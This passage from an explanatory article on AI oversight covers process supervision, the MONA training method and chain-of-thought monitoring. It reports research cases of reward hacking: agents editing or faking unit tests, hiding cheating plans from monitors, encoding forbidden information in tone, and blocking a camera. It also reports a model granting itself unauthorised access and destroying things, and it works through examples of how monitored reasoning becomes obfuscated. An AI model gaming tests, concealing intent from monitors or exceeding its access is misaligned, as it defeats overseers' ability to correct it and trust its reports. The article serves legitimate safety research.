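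That factor can still be large. Under the bound, *N* may need to grow as fast as the cube of *H* to keep the error fixed, so a task ten times as long might need up to 1,000 times as many attempts. The count of 20 combinations also depends on the same situation recurring in different solutions. In a language model, the state normally includes everything written so far, so covering the last step means covering the entire sequence. *C* can then be enormous, which weakens the guarantee for both kinds of supervision. The proof removes a reason to think outcome supervision must fail, but it doesn't show how much data a real model needs.

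Training a model only on outcomes can also make it a good judge of steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained small models to grade other models' solutions. The grader reasons about a solution, labels each step, and judges whether the answer is correct. Its reward is 1 if its judgment of the answer is right and 0 if not, and the step labels don't affect the reward. After training on only 3,200 solutions, a grader with 4 billion parameters improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step. GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 without special training.

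To explain this, the researchers derive a minimum for how much the grader's reasoning *Z* must reveal about the correctness of the steps, *Y*:

*I*(*Z*; *Y* | *S*) ≥ *H*(*D* | *S*) − *H*_b(*P*ₑ) − *H*(*D* | *Y*, *S*)

*D* is whether the answer is correct, *S* is what the network represents before it starts to reason, and *P*ₑ is how often its verdict is wrong. *I* measures information and *H* uncertainty, while *H*_b is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. The minimum is high if the verdict is hard to guess before any reasoning, the grader is usually right, and knowing which steps are correct nearly determines whether the answer is correct. Mathematics meets the last condition well. In tests with AI agents that use tools, where a step's quality is less closely tied to success, the same grader's accuracy in finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

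Fan and colleagues confirm and extend the earlier surprising finding about reward models. But they too trained a grader, which has to examine the steps to judge a solution. A model rewarded for solving problems only has to reach the right answer, so their result doesn't show that outcome training makes that model's written steps valid.

Learned step graders remain useful for choosing between solutions, but using them as the main reward, in place of the program-checked results that developers now favour, causes problems. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on such graders' scores can exploit their quirks without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises a similar concern and adds that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent is correct. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), research on step rewards still concentrates on formal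 reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. The original argument for process supervision as a safety measure concerned work very different from formal reasoning.

### The safety case

Stuhlmüller and Byun made that case in *The spectrum* (2022), written for Ought, a research organisation that was building AI tools for reasoning. They note that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before anyone had seen it work, because it consisted of well-understood parts and followed a well-understood plan. Stuhlmüller and Byun want people to be able to trust AI systems for the same kind of reason. For instance, a system that advises a business could learn to recommend actions that a well-informed person judges sensible in advance, instead of learning from profits.

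"Supervise Process, not Outcomes" gives two reasons for preferring to supervise the process. For some of the most important tasks, such as predicting the effects of a policy over several decades, the outcomes arrive too late to train on. And when outcomes are available, people can measure only whether things seem good. A sufficiently capable system that optimises such a measure will eventually raise it by deception or by tampering with sensors, if that is easier than doing the work. The paper calls supervising the process "safety by construction" because it doesn't rely on a measure the system could game.

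Stuhlmüller and Byun expect strong pressure towards optimising for outcomes. A developer who starts with a system of understandable parts can almost always improve some overall score by training all the parts together on that score. The parts then gradually lose the separate roles that made them understandable. Stuhlmüller and Byun hope that process-based systems could resist such changes, but admit that this arrangement is less stable than optimising for outcomes.

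*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes more than grading each step, because a developer can reward every step and still train the model to maximise the total reward over the whole task. The model then learns to take steps that look good and also lead to a high reward later. If a harmless-looking first step makes cheating possible in the fifth, the reward for the fifth step reinforces the first.

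### Looking one step ahead

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method that the authors developed at Google DeepMind. It stops later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action *a* in state *s*ᵢ that maximises the reward now plus the expected rewards to come:

*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*) + E[ *γ* *r*ᵢ₊₁ + *γ*² *r*ᵢ₊₂ + … ]

MONA replaces everything after the first term with an overseer's approval:

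*r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, *a*)

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The model proposes a step, the overseer judges it without seeing what it leads to, and the algorithm adjusts the model on that basis alone. The model can still learn to take steps whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can foresee those benefits.

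Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer scores the tests, and the reward for the program is the share of those tests it passes. The overseer can check that the tests are correct but not whether they are thorough, so thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.8. The program then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ignoring the discount *γ*, ordinary training favours trivial tests, because they lead to a total reward of 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, while thorough tests lead to 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. MONA counts only the 0.8 when it trains the test-writing step, so the model has no incentive to write trivial tests, even though the overseer never noticed the problem.

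Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment much like this with Gemini 1.5 Flash. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests. Its reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. When trained with MONA and the same rewards for each step, the model earned less reward but wrote better programs.

In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always determined the correct decision, while cash flow matched that decision only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model avoided the penalty but still made better decisions than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey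 nationality through tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. When the researchers swapped the nationality and changed nothing else, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply, but the MONA-trained model's stayed the same.

The penalty probably did not cause the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still conveyed the information through tone. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality.

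The last experiment used a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that an ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases. The MONA agent never did, and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

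Heath replaced that agent's perfect overseer with one that had learned to judge from examples. In the best run with the learned overseer, the agent also never cheated, but it did what it was supposed to do only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have needed more training.

The overseer's approval must not depend on the outcome. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden signals returned because they helped the copy score well. Math-Shepherd gets its step labels similarly, by continuing from a step and checking the result. Such labels may be accurate enough for mathematics, but using them as approval would defeat the purpose of MONA.

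MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. After writing good tests, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise keeping each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately.

### What approval costs

A model trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less reward than one trained to maximise it. The standard example of what might be lost is Move 37, which AlphaGo played in a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer judging the move in advance would probably not have approved it.

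Byrnes thinks the loss could be so great that a very advanced AI trained this way would achieve nothing significant. Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper the steel in its bolts. This may be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't know that. She would have to prefer the proposal to perhaps a million similar ones that lead nowhere, not just find it reasonable, because the AI has no stake in whether the aeroplane gets built. To judge that well, she might have to redo much of the project.

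Proposals to gather information are especially hard to judge. An AI may say it needs to buy a document on laser safety because it is unsure of a rule. The auditor knows whether she is unsure of the rule herself, but she can't tell whether the AI is. Training would therefore favour requests that sound useful to her over requests that fill real gaps in the AI's knowledge.

One reply is that judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. Farquhar and colleagues don't require that the overseer could finish the task herself. The AI can explain its proposal, and she can consult a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. They prove that if the overseer correctly estimates how well an expert would do after each possible step, a perfectly optimised MONA model does at least as well as the expert. It can do better than the expert, which an imitator cannot, because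 it picks the best next step at every point.

However, stronger overseers bring back some of the danger. Traders in a prediction market might notice a hidden signal in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that the signal shouldn't be there. The overseer would then unknowingly approve the cheating. An AI that explains its proposals also has more opportunity to mislead the overseer within a single step.

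Byrnes accepts that the method solves a real problem. In ordinary training, an AI might take a small, unnoticed step towards gaining power, do better at its task as a result, and learn to take larger ones. If approval comes before the action, success in the world can't reinforce such steps. Karnofsky concedes that the AI will learn to make its proposals look better than they are, but argues that this sort of habit doesn't lead to catastrophe, and Byrnes tends to agree.

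Karnofsky and Byrnes disagree more about the thinking between proposals. Karnofsky thinks an AI trained this way is noticeably less likely to develop dangerous goals of its own. Byrnes replies that hours of unread thinking would still train it to plan ahead and predict its auditor's reactions, skills it could later use for other ends. Approving a proposal reinforces whatever thinking led to it, so between proposals the method works like outcome supervision, with the overseer's opinion as the outcome.

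Byrnes bases his estimate of how much capability process supervision would sacrifice on the assumption that future AI will learn somewhat as a human brain does, and he warns that the estimate may not apply to language models. He also allows that, for the systems that existed when he wrote, process supervision may not reduce capability and may even increase it, which fits Lightman and colleagues' results.

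How much an overseer gives up by supervising the process also depends on how good the outcome measure is. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so an overseer who rejects Move 37 loses something valuable. In the test-writing experiment, the reward lost under MONA came from trivial tests, and the programs were better without it. The aeroplane is a harder case because whether it flies is an excellent measure of the design, but nobody will know the result until long after the AI sends its email about the bolts.

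## What happens to reasoning when training rewards or penalises it?

Rewarding valid reasoning steps can improve a model's mathematics, but penalising plans to cheat may not improve its honesty in the same way. A developer who wants a more honest coding agent could lower the reward for any attempt in which the agent writes that it will fake its tests. OpenAI published an experiment in March 2025 that used almost exactly this method, and much of the cheating continued even though the plans disappeared from the model's reasoning.

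### What a monitor catches by reading the reasoning

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues first describe a real training run for what was then OpenAI's most advanced model. The model had to add features to software projects so that all the unit tests passed. During training, a second model, GPT-4o, read each attempt for signs that the first model had got round the tests without writing working code. In one attempt, the first model wrote that a genuine solution would be hard and that it could "fudge" the function that the tests checked. It then made the function report success every time.

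Two tricks spread to nearly all the training environments. In one, the agent ended the program before all the tests had run, and in the other, it made the program skip tests. Both left traces in the code, so the researchers could later find each use with a simple text search and work out how many uses each kind of monitor had caught.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both together |
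|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs only | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Chain of thought, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The monitor that read the chain of thought did not raise many more false alarms. About 77% of its flags matched one of the two tricks, compared with 81% for the monitor that saw only actions and outputs. Both monitors checked for any kind of misbehaviour, so some of their other flags were probably correct too.

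The monitor, GPT-4o, flagged the skipped tests before the researchers noticed them. It also caught rarer tricks that worked only on particular problems, such as writing an empty placeholder where the tests checked too little, or copying the expected values out of the test files. GPT-4o was much worse at programming than the agent it monitored, but recognising a stated plan to fudge a function takes less skill than finding the flaw in a complicated program. The researchers used the monitor's findings to repair the environments, and the two widespread tricks quickly became rare.

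The 95% figure covers only tricks that somebody found. Baker and colleagues say they have come across few that the monitor missed, but they did not search systematically.

### Penalising the plan

The researchers next trained a less advanced model and deliberately gave it an easy way to cheat, telling the agent not to edit the tests but doing nothing to prevent it. They counted an attempt as cheating if the code passed all the tests with the agent's edits in place but failed at least one after they undid those edits. This definition misses other ways to cheat, such as writing the expected answers into the program. But when the researchers looked through the attempts, they found that editing the tests was the method of cheating the agent learned most easily.

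One agent, trained on the test results alone, soon learned that editing the tests was easier than fixing the software, and wrote as much in its reasoning. Halfway through training, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost every case of this cheating. A second agent, trained to pass the tests without setting off the same monitor, produced more genuine solutions than the first and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. In a typical example, the agent's reasoning discussed a few sensible approaches and some functions it wanted to check, and then the agent edited a test to make it pass.

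The results depended heavily on how long the agents had trained. The researchers also used the monitor as a filter, letting each agent try a problem up to 32 times until the monitor accepted an attempt. Early in training, the penalised agent's accepted attempts included more genuine solutions than the unpenalised agent's and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, cheating rose quickly among the penalised agent's accepted attempts. It stayed low for the unpenalised agent because the monitor could still detect and reject that agent's cheating. The drawback of the filter was that by the middle of training, the unpenalised agent often couldn't produce an acceptable attempt in 32 tries.

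Anthropic found a similar difference between light and heavy pressure in April 2026, without training a model. It had Claude Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably detected, to make the hacks less noticeable. After one rewrite, the monitor's detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but it still flagged every hack often enough for Anthropic to treat it as a severe issue. After up to ten rounds of rewriting, in which the model could see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the repeated rewriting an unrealistically hard test because it does not train its models against the monitor.

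OpenAI's researchers could see when the agent began to hide its cheating only because they had built a task in which they could detect cheating without the monitor. Developers have no such check on most tasks, so when the monitor flags less cheating, they can't tell whether the agent has stopped cheating or just stopped mentioning it.

Concealment was fairly easy in this experiment, because the monitor couldn't see the agent's actions and editing a test needs little written reasoning. Baker and colleagues expect more complex cheating to be harder to combine with innocent-looking reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite four later studies that also found that pressure from a monitor made models harder to monitor.

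Baker and colleagues think an "evil" thought should not matter unless it eventually affects an output. Their result also matters to anyone who objects to such thoughts in themselves, because the penalty may have removed them only from the text.

### Why the statement goes and the cheating stays

Suppose that faking the tests earns the coding agent a reward of 1, while honest work earns 0.3 on average because the software is hard to repair. The developer then adds a penalty of 0.8 whenever the agent states an intention to fake. Faking with a stated plan now earns 0.2, less than honest work. Faking without stating the plan still earns 1, so training still favours faking but now discourages the agent from stating its plan.

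The same numbers can show why a little of this training looks like a success. Suppose the agent starts by faking with a stated plan in 60% of its attempts, working honestly in 39.9% and faking without a stated plan in 0.1%. In each round of training, the algorithm multiplies each share by *e*ʳ, where *r* is the average reward for that kind of attempt, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

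| | Start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 39.9% | 50% | 23% |
| Faking with a stated plan | 60% | 46% | 13% |
| Faking without a stated plan | 0.1% | 4% | 64% |
| Share of faking that shows in the text | 99.8% | 92% | 17% |

After five rounds, honest work has increased by ten percentage points, and a monitor that reads the text can still catch most of the faking. Unstated faking is rare then, but it grows fastest because it has the highest reward, and after ten rounds it accounts for most attempts. A developer who can see only the stated plans will think the agent is steadily improving, because stated plans to fake fall from 60% of attempts to 46% and then to 13%. The agent even cheats less than it would have without the penalty, as in OpenAI's experiment. Without a penalty, faking would reach 98% of attempts after five rounds.

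Increasing the penalty on stated plans wouldn't help, because it doesn't apply to unstated faking. Having the monitor read the agent's actions too would help somewhat. If it caught 60% of unstated fakes, as OpenAI's monitor that read only actions and outputs did, their average reward would fall to 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52, which is still more than honest work earns. With a penalty of 0.8, the monitor would have to catch more than 87.5% of them to make honest work the better option. With a penalty of 1.2, catching 60% would be enough, at least at first. But a monitor misses some kinds of fakes more often than others, and further training would favour those kinds.

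Penalising stated plans to cheat can work if the agent can't cheat reliably without writing out a plan. Suppose faking succeeds only one time in five when the agent leaves the plan out of its reasoning. Faking without a stated plan then earns 0.2 on average, and honest work is the best option. Complex cheating would be harder to hide than editing a test because it depends more on written planning.

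The most reliable remedy is to repair the tests so that faking a pass earns no reward, as OpenAI did in its real training run. Honest work is then the agent's best option, even if the developer doesn't penalise the reasoning. But the developer first has to learn that the tests are faulty, and one of the best ways to do so is to read a chain of thought in which the agent still freely mentions faking them.

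### Aligned, orthogonal and conflicting rewards

Researchers in some earlier studies penalised models for the content of their reasoning and found that the text stayed readable. In 2026, Max Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an explanation that also lets developers predict, before training, whether a reward will make the text misleading.

Kaufmann and colleagues divide the reward into two parts, one that depends only on the final output and one that depends only on the chain of thought. The model earns the first by doing whatever computation produces a high-scoring output, but it can earn the second just by writing certain words and avoiding others. They assume that the model initially writes down the important steps of its reasoning. Training can then make the text misleading if no wording that earns the second reward can describe the computation that earns the first.

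In that case, the two rewards conflict. The coding agent with the penalised plans is an example, because it earns the most reward by planning to cheat, but any text that describes that plan is penalised.

The rewards are orthogonal if some text would both score well and describe the computation accurately. For example, a developer might reward the agent for reasoning in capital letters. The agent can still write in capital letters that it is going to cheat, so its reasoning is as useful for monitoring as before.

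The rewards are aligned if writing high-scoring text makes the model do computation that also improves its output. Rewarding valid steps in a proof has this effect, because a model that writes only valid steps is more likely to reach a correct result.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested these predictions on two tasks. In one, the model had to track a series of coin flips and report the final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coins. In the other, the model wrote code containing a backdoor, a hidden weakness that someone could exploit later, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. They combined each task with several rewards for the text. They also ran a version that left the weights unchanged, so the model could learn from rewards only through its prompt.

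Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were orthogonal or aligned. One of the conflicting rewards, which was unrelated to misbehaviour, penalised long reasoning about the coin flips. This pushed the model into abbreviations so terse that a reader could no longer be sure what it was reasoning about. A length penalty would presumably do less harm on a task where the model uses more words than it needs.

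Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise than the others. The models tended so strongly to reason openly that they needed a lot of training before they would write one thing while computing another. Kaufmann and colleagues think this helps explain why some earlier studies found no obfuscated reasoning even though their rewards encouraged it. In the invented example, unstated faking starts at 0.1% of attempts. If it started at one in a billion, the agent might never try it during training, and the algorithm would have nothing to reinforce.

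This protection may weaken as models gain more control over what they write. GPT-6 Astra can follow instructions about its reasoning that earlier models nearly always broke, so it might produce innocent-looking reasoning more often, even before any training encourages it.

Ordinary process supervision of mathematics is an aligned reward. The model that wrote that there are two days in a day would have lost reward for that step, and could have earned it back by writing a correct step that led to the same answer. But Baker and colleagues point out that penalising an agent through a monitor of its reasoning is also process supervision, and in their experiment the penalty conflicted with the reward for passing tests. They conclude that the usual view of process supervision as the safer method is too simple, and recommend keeping some outcome supervision so that models can reason freely.

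Whether a penalty is in conflict therefore depends on the output reward as well as on the penalty. If nobody could fake the tests, a penalty for mentioning fakes would not harm monitorability, because an honest agent could avoid it and still describe everything it did. But a developer can only know that the penalty is safe if she knows that cheating doesn't increase the output reward, in which case she has little need for the penalty.

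A developer can sometimes avoid the conflict by removing the reward for the task itself. When Anthropic's staff first used Claude Mythos Preview, it occasionally gave itself access rights it was not supposed to have, or destroyed things to get round an obstacle. Anthropic responded by adding training environments that were likely to elicit this behaviour and penalised it. These environments gave no reward for completing the task, because that would have encouraged the model to misbehave in less noticeable ways. Anthropic was penalising conduct rather than reasoning, but the same logic applies to reasoning, since training does not encourage a model to hide a shortcut that earns no reward.

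Kaufmann and colleagues predict what happens when a developer rewards the reasoning text. Their predictions don't cover every loss of monitorability, since Yan and Hewitt found that a faulty reward on the output alone can leave the reasoning uninformative.

### When graders saw the reasoning by accident

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to avoid grading their models' reasoning, but in 2026 both disclosed that they had done so by mistake.

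In April, Anthropic disclosed in its risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given the programs that calculate rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases, these programs included models trained to predict which answers people prefer. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

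Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly changed the model's reasoning. Results from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without giving itself away, gave some cause for concern. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate had risen from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Another test was more reassuring, because Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems just as well when researchers replaced its written reasoning with a paraphrase, so it was not using the exact wording as a private code. But the test could not detect whether the original reasoning left anything out.

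This was not the first such error at the company. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a separate error that exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning, less than 0.01%, mostly near the end of training. It also notes that the reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4 had been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. Anthropic has since said that its work on a pilot risk report in 2025 supported changes to training meant to make its models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

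Redwood suggests that someone could have caught the larger error in a few hours by checking 100 random examples of what the reward programs received. If an error affects 8% of episodes, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of including at least one affected episode. For an error that affects 0.01% of episodes, the chance is only about 1%. Redwood therefore also proposes an automated test, in which a program changes the chain of thought, leaves the rest of the attempt alone and checks whether the reward changes.

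*Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post by thezvi (2026), quotes new estimates from Anthropic's August 2026 report of the share of episodes with exposed reasoning that the company trained on. The share was 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, and less than 0.3% for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that it had believed it had removed almost all sources of leakage, but then found others. According to thezvi, Anthropic now thinks the exposure substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview, as the model's SHADE-Arena results suggest, but sees no sign that its reasoning became less faithful.

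In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had also made this mistake, which Redwood had praised it for apparently avoiding. OpenAI had built a system to detect training on chains of thought and run it on past training. The system found that some of the models used as graders had been able to read the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of attempts.

OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had no substantial effect. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines its reasons. Access to the chain of thought had made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores had stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that the monitorability score was unaffected. It also ran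 several experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning to see how much grading it takes to change a chain of thought. All but one of these experiments used more graded samples than any of the released models had been exposed to.

Redwood mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models. It still worried that training might have suppressed rare remarks. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scored, and that the grader had penalised only those mentions. The penalty would have affected just 15 in every million attempts overall. The model could still have learned to stop making such remarks, and its monitorability score would have stayed the same because the rest of its reasoning hadn't changed.

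OpenAI's staff told Redwood they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood also thought it unlikely, and estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the exposure had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or similarly worrying things. But Redwood found the possibility hard to rule out from published research, because even a tiny fraction of a leading model's training may exceed the amount used in most experiments.

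In that scenario, monitoring could still stop most harmful actions, since the model would probably have to reason about them in writing when carrying them out. But the developer would lose the early warning that the model had such a goal. A monitorability score based on the model's behaviour on particular tests is poorly suited to detecting that loss.

Grading a model's reasoning could also affect later models that learn from its transcripts. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts written by earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the first models in that chain had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research has a similar concern about OpenAI's models, and warns critics against focusing too much on accidental grading when effects inherited from earlier models may matter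 more.

### The case for grading the reasoning anyway

Developers have good reasons to want some control over what a chain of thought contains. Baker and colleagues mention that companies may want to show the text to users, which means it must meet their content policies, and that shorter reasoning is cheaper to produce. But companies can avoid altering the reasoning by showing users a summary instead and paying for the longer text.

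In OpenAI's experiment, the agent trained lightly with a penalty on its reasoning solved more problems honestly than the agent trained without the penalty, and cheated no more. A developer who refuses to grade the reasoning gives up that improvement, which Baker and colleagues count as part of the "monitorability tax". They think developers should accept this loss, because a developer without an independent measure of cheating cannot tell when to stop penalising the reasoning. This argument is weaker for tasks where such a measure exists. They also suggest that developers might grade only part of the chain of thought and leave the rest ungraded for monitoring, though they did not test this.

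A more recent approach is to reward openness instead of good intentions. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) add a training stage that increases the mutual information between the chain of thought and the output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose the coding agent fakes its tests in half of its attempts. If it states a plan to fake them in all of those attempts and no others, the text removes all uncertainty about whether it faked them, and the mutual information is one bit. If the text looks equally innocent whether or not the agent fakes them, the mutual information is zero.

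Under this measure, an agent that openly plans and carries out a fake scores as well as one that openly plans and carries out a repair, so it has no incentive to hide the fake. In three models whose reasoning had become less informative, Anwar and colleagues' method restored most or all of the lost monitorability. It also helped models without that problem, and monitors of their reasoning became better at predicting unsafe behaviour. This improvement matters because a private code could also have high mutual information with the output, but it would not have helped a monitor that couldn't read it.

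The training can make reasoning more useful as evidence, but it doesn't make the agent behave better. The developer still has to stop the fakes another way, and if she does so by penalising the plans the agent now states openly, she brings the conflict back.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proposes a more direct reward for disclosure. The researchers add something to the prompt that may influence the model and specify an outcome to look for. One grader checks whether the answer matches that outcome, without seeing the reasoning. A second grader checks whether the reasoning openly cites the added material as a reason and commits to the outcome, without seeing the answer. The model earns 4 points if both checks pass, loses 2 if only one does, and gets 0 if neither does.

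A model that gives the target answer therefore scores much higher if it discloses the influence than if it hides it. But a model also scores higher by being influenced and admitting it than by ignoring the influence, which earns nothing. If the added material were a misleading hint and the target were the wrong answer it suggested, the reward would encourage the model to follow the hint, much as a bonus for every declared bribe would encourage an official to take bribes.

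## Does leaving the reasoning ungraded keep it readable?

A developer can leave the reasoning out of the reward instead of rewarding disclosure. OpenAI tries to do this, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains why in *An Alien Mind* (2026). Much of a reasoning model's capability comes from the text it writes to itself. If training rewards only the results of that reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad idea or objective in the text. The coding agent that fakes its tests earns the same reward whether or not it states its plan.

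Pachocki values the policy because it lets OpenAI monitor whatever a model gains by reasoning in writing. He doesn't claim it exposes everything, since a bad tendency that needs no written reasoning may never appear in the text.

This matters to OpenAI because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations. Its researchers have to observe what happens, and the chain of thought lets them see some of the process as well as the result. Pachocki thinks that being able to check alignment methods this way is arguably more important at present than the methods themselves. He also says that when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought mainly to avoid pressure to supervise that reasoning.

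A comparison at Google supports the policy. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the Gemini 4 Argon safety card on an experimental training run in which the reward could depend on the model's thoughts. Over the run, features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward had no access to the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is close to a direct test of the policy, but it was small and did not involve a production model.

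Pachocki advises developers to optimise for outcomes and leave the process alone, which is the opposite of Ought's safety case for process supervision. Both worry that optimising hard for a measure makes it unreliable, but the measure Ought wanted to protect was people's judgement of whether a result is good, while for Pachocki it is the text that shows how the model got there.

A developer might try to satisfy both by approving an agent's actions in advance, as MONA does, without grading its reasoning. This works only if judging the actions doesn't change the reasoning.

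### How a reward on the output reaches the reasoning

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, shows that training against monitors that see only a model's output can still obfuscate its reasoning. Such training was an obvious compromise after OpenAI's experiment with penalised plans. The paper identifies two mechanisms that cause the obfuscation.

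The first is generalisation. The same network writes the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may start to do the same with its reasoning. Similarly, a shop assistant who trains herself never to complain in front of customers might also stop complaining in her diary.

The second mechanism would operate even if the model never generalised in this way. The output depends on the text before it, so safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely. When training rewards that output, it also reinforces the reasoning before it, even though no grader has read that reasoning.

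Suppose the coding agent fakes its tests in every attempt, and a monitor reads only its final report to the user. The report contains something suspicious 50% of the time when the agent's reasoning states its plan, and 20% of the time when the reasoning is bland. With a penalty of 1 for each suspicious report, the average reward is 0.3 lower when the agent states its plan. If bland reasoning starts at 1% of attempts and the shares change each round by the same rule as in the earlier example, it reaches 17% after ten rounds and 80% after twenty, while the agent continues to fake its tests in every attempt.

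Each mechanism suggests a remedy. A developer could stop the generalisation by having one network write the reasoning and another write the output, so that training the second to look safe leaves the first unchanged. For the other mechanism, she could stop applying the penalty to every token. If *R* is the reward for the task and *P* is the penalty for a suspicious output, she could update the weights in the direction

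E[ *R* × Σ_reasoning ∇log *π* + (*R* − *P*) × Σ_output ∇log *π* ]

The first sum covers the reasoning tokens and the second the output tokens. Training still reinforces the reasoning when the task goes well, but the penalty no longer affects it. In the example, open and bland reasoning earn the same *R*, so training would no longer favour the bland kind.

The ICLR paper introduces two mitigations for the two mechanisms and reports a Pareto improvement over regular training in monitorability and task performance, meaning that developers can gain on one without losing on the other. But even if *R* were perfectly separated from *P*, pressure to make the report look good would still reach the reasoning if *R* came partly from people's ratings of the report.

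Outcome rewards can also distort reasoning without any monitor. According to Pachocki, a model with generally well-behaved thoughts may learn motivated reasoning after enough training on very hard objectives, adjusting its thoughts until they permit whatever achieves the goal. The coding agent might write that a failing test looks outdated and that correcting it would help the user. A monitor looking for an intention to cheat would find none, even though the agent had no incentive to hide one. The text accurately records how the agent reached a convenient conclusion that its training gave it an incentive to reach.

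Pachocki's argument addresses one reason a model's reasoning might become misleading, but it doesn't give a reason for the reasoning to stay clear. A model rewarded only for results can reason in any style that helps it get them. According to OpenAI's system card, testers at UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. They could generally understand the text, but more of its phrases had no clear meaning. They also found preliminary evidence that it becomes harder to read later in long tasks.

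### When reasoning and messages mix

Leaving the reasoning ungraded also requires a boundary between reasoning and everything else the model produces. That boundary was fairly simple to draw when a model thought and then answered a question. Pachocki says models now work in more complex environments, where their reasoning is increasingly mixed with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which blurs the boundary OpenAI wants to preserve.

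Suppose the coding agent gives part of its work to a helper agent and writes, "If the date fix fails, we can edit the test." This is an instruction to another agent, so it seems right to supervise it. But the agent may also be forming its plan in the message. Penalising such messages may teach the agents to plan in innocent-sounding language, but if the developer ignores them, nothing in training discourages the agents from telling one another to cheat.

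The boundary between reasoning and conduct matters a great deal when a developer grades a model's conduct but not its reasoning. Levy thought a similar boundary, between planning a route and drawing it on a map, would matter little.

Leaving the reasoning ungraded also doesn't control what a model learns from its training documents, and documents about monitoring can change what it writes.

### Shorter reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

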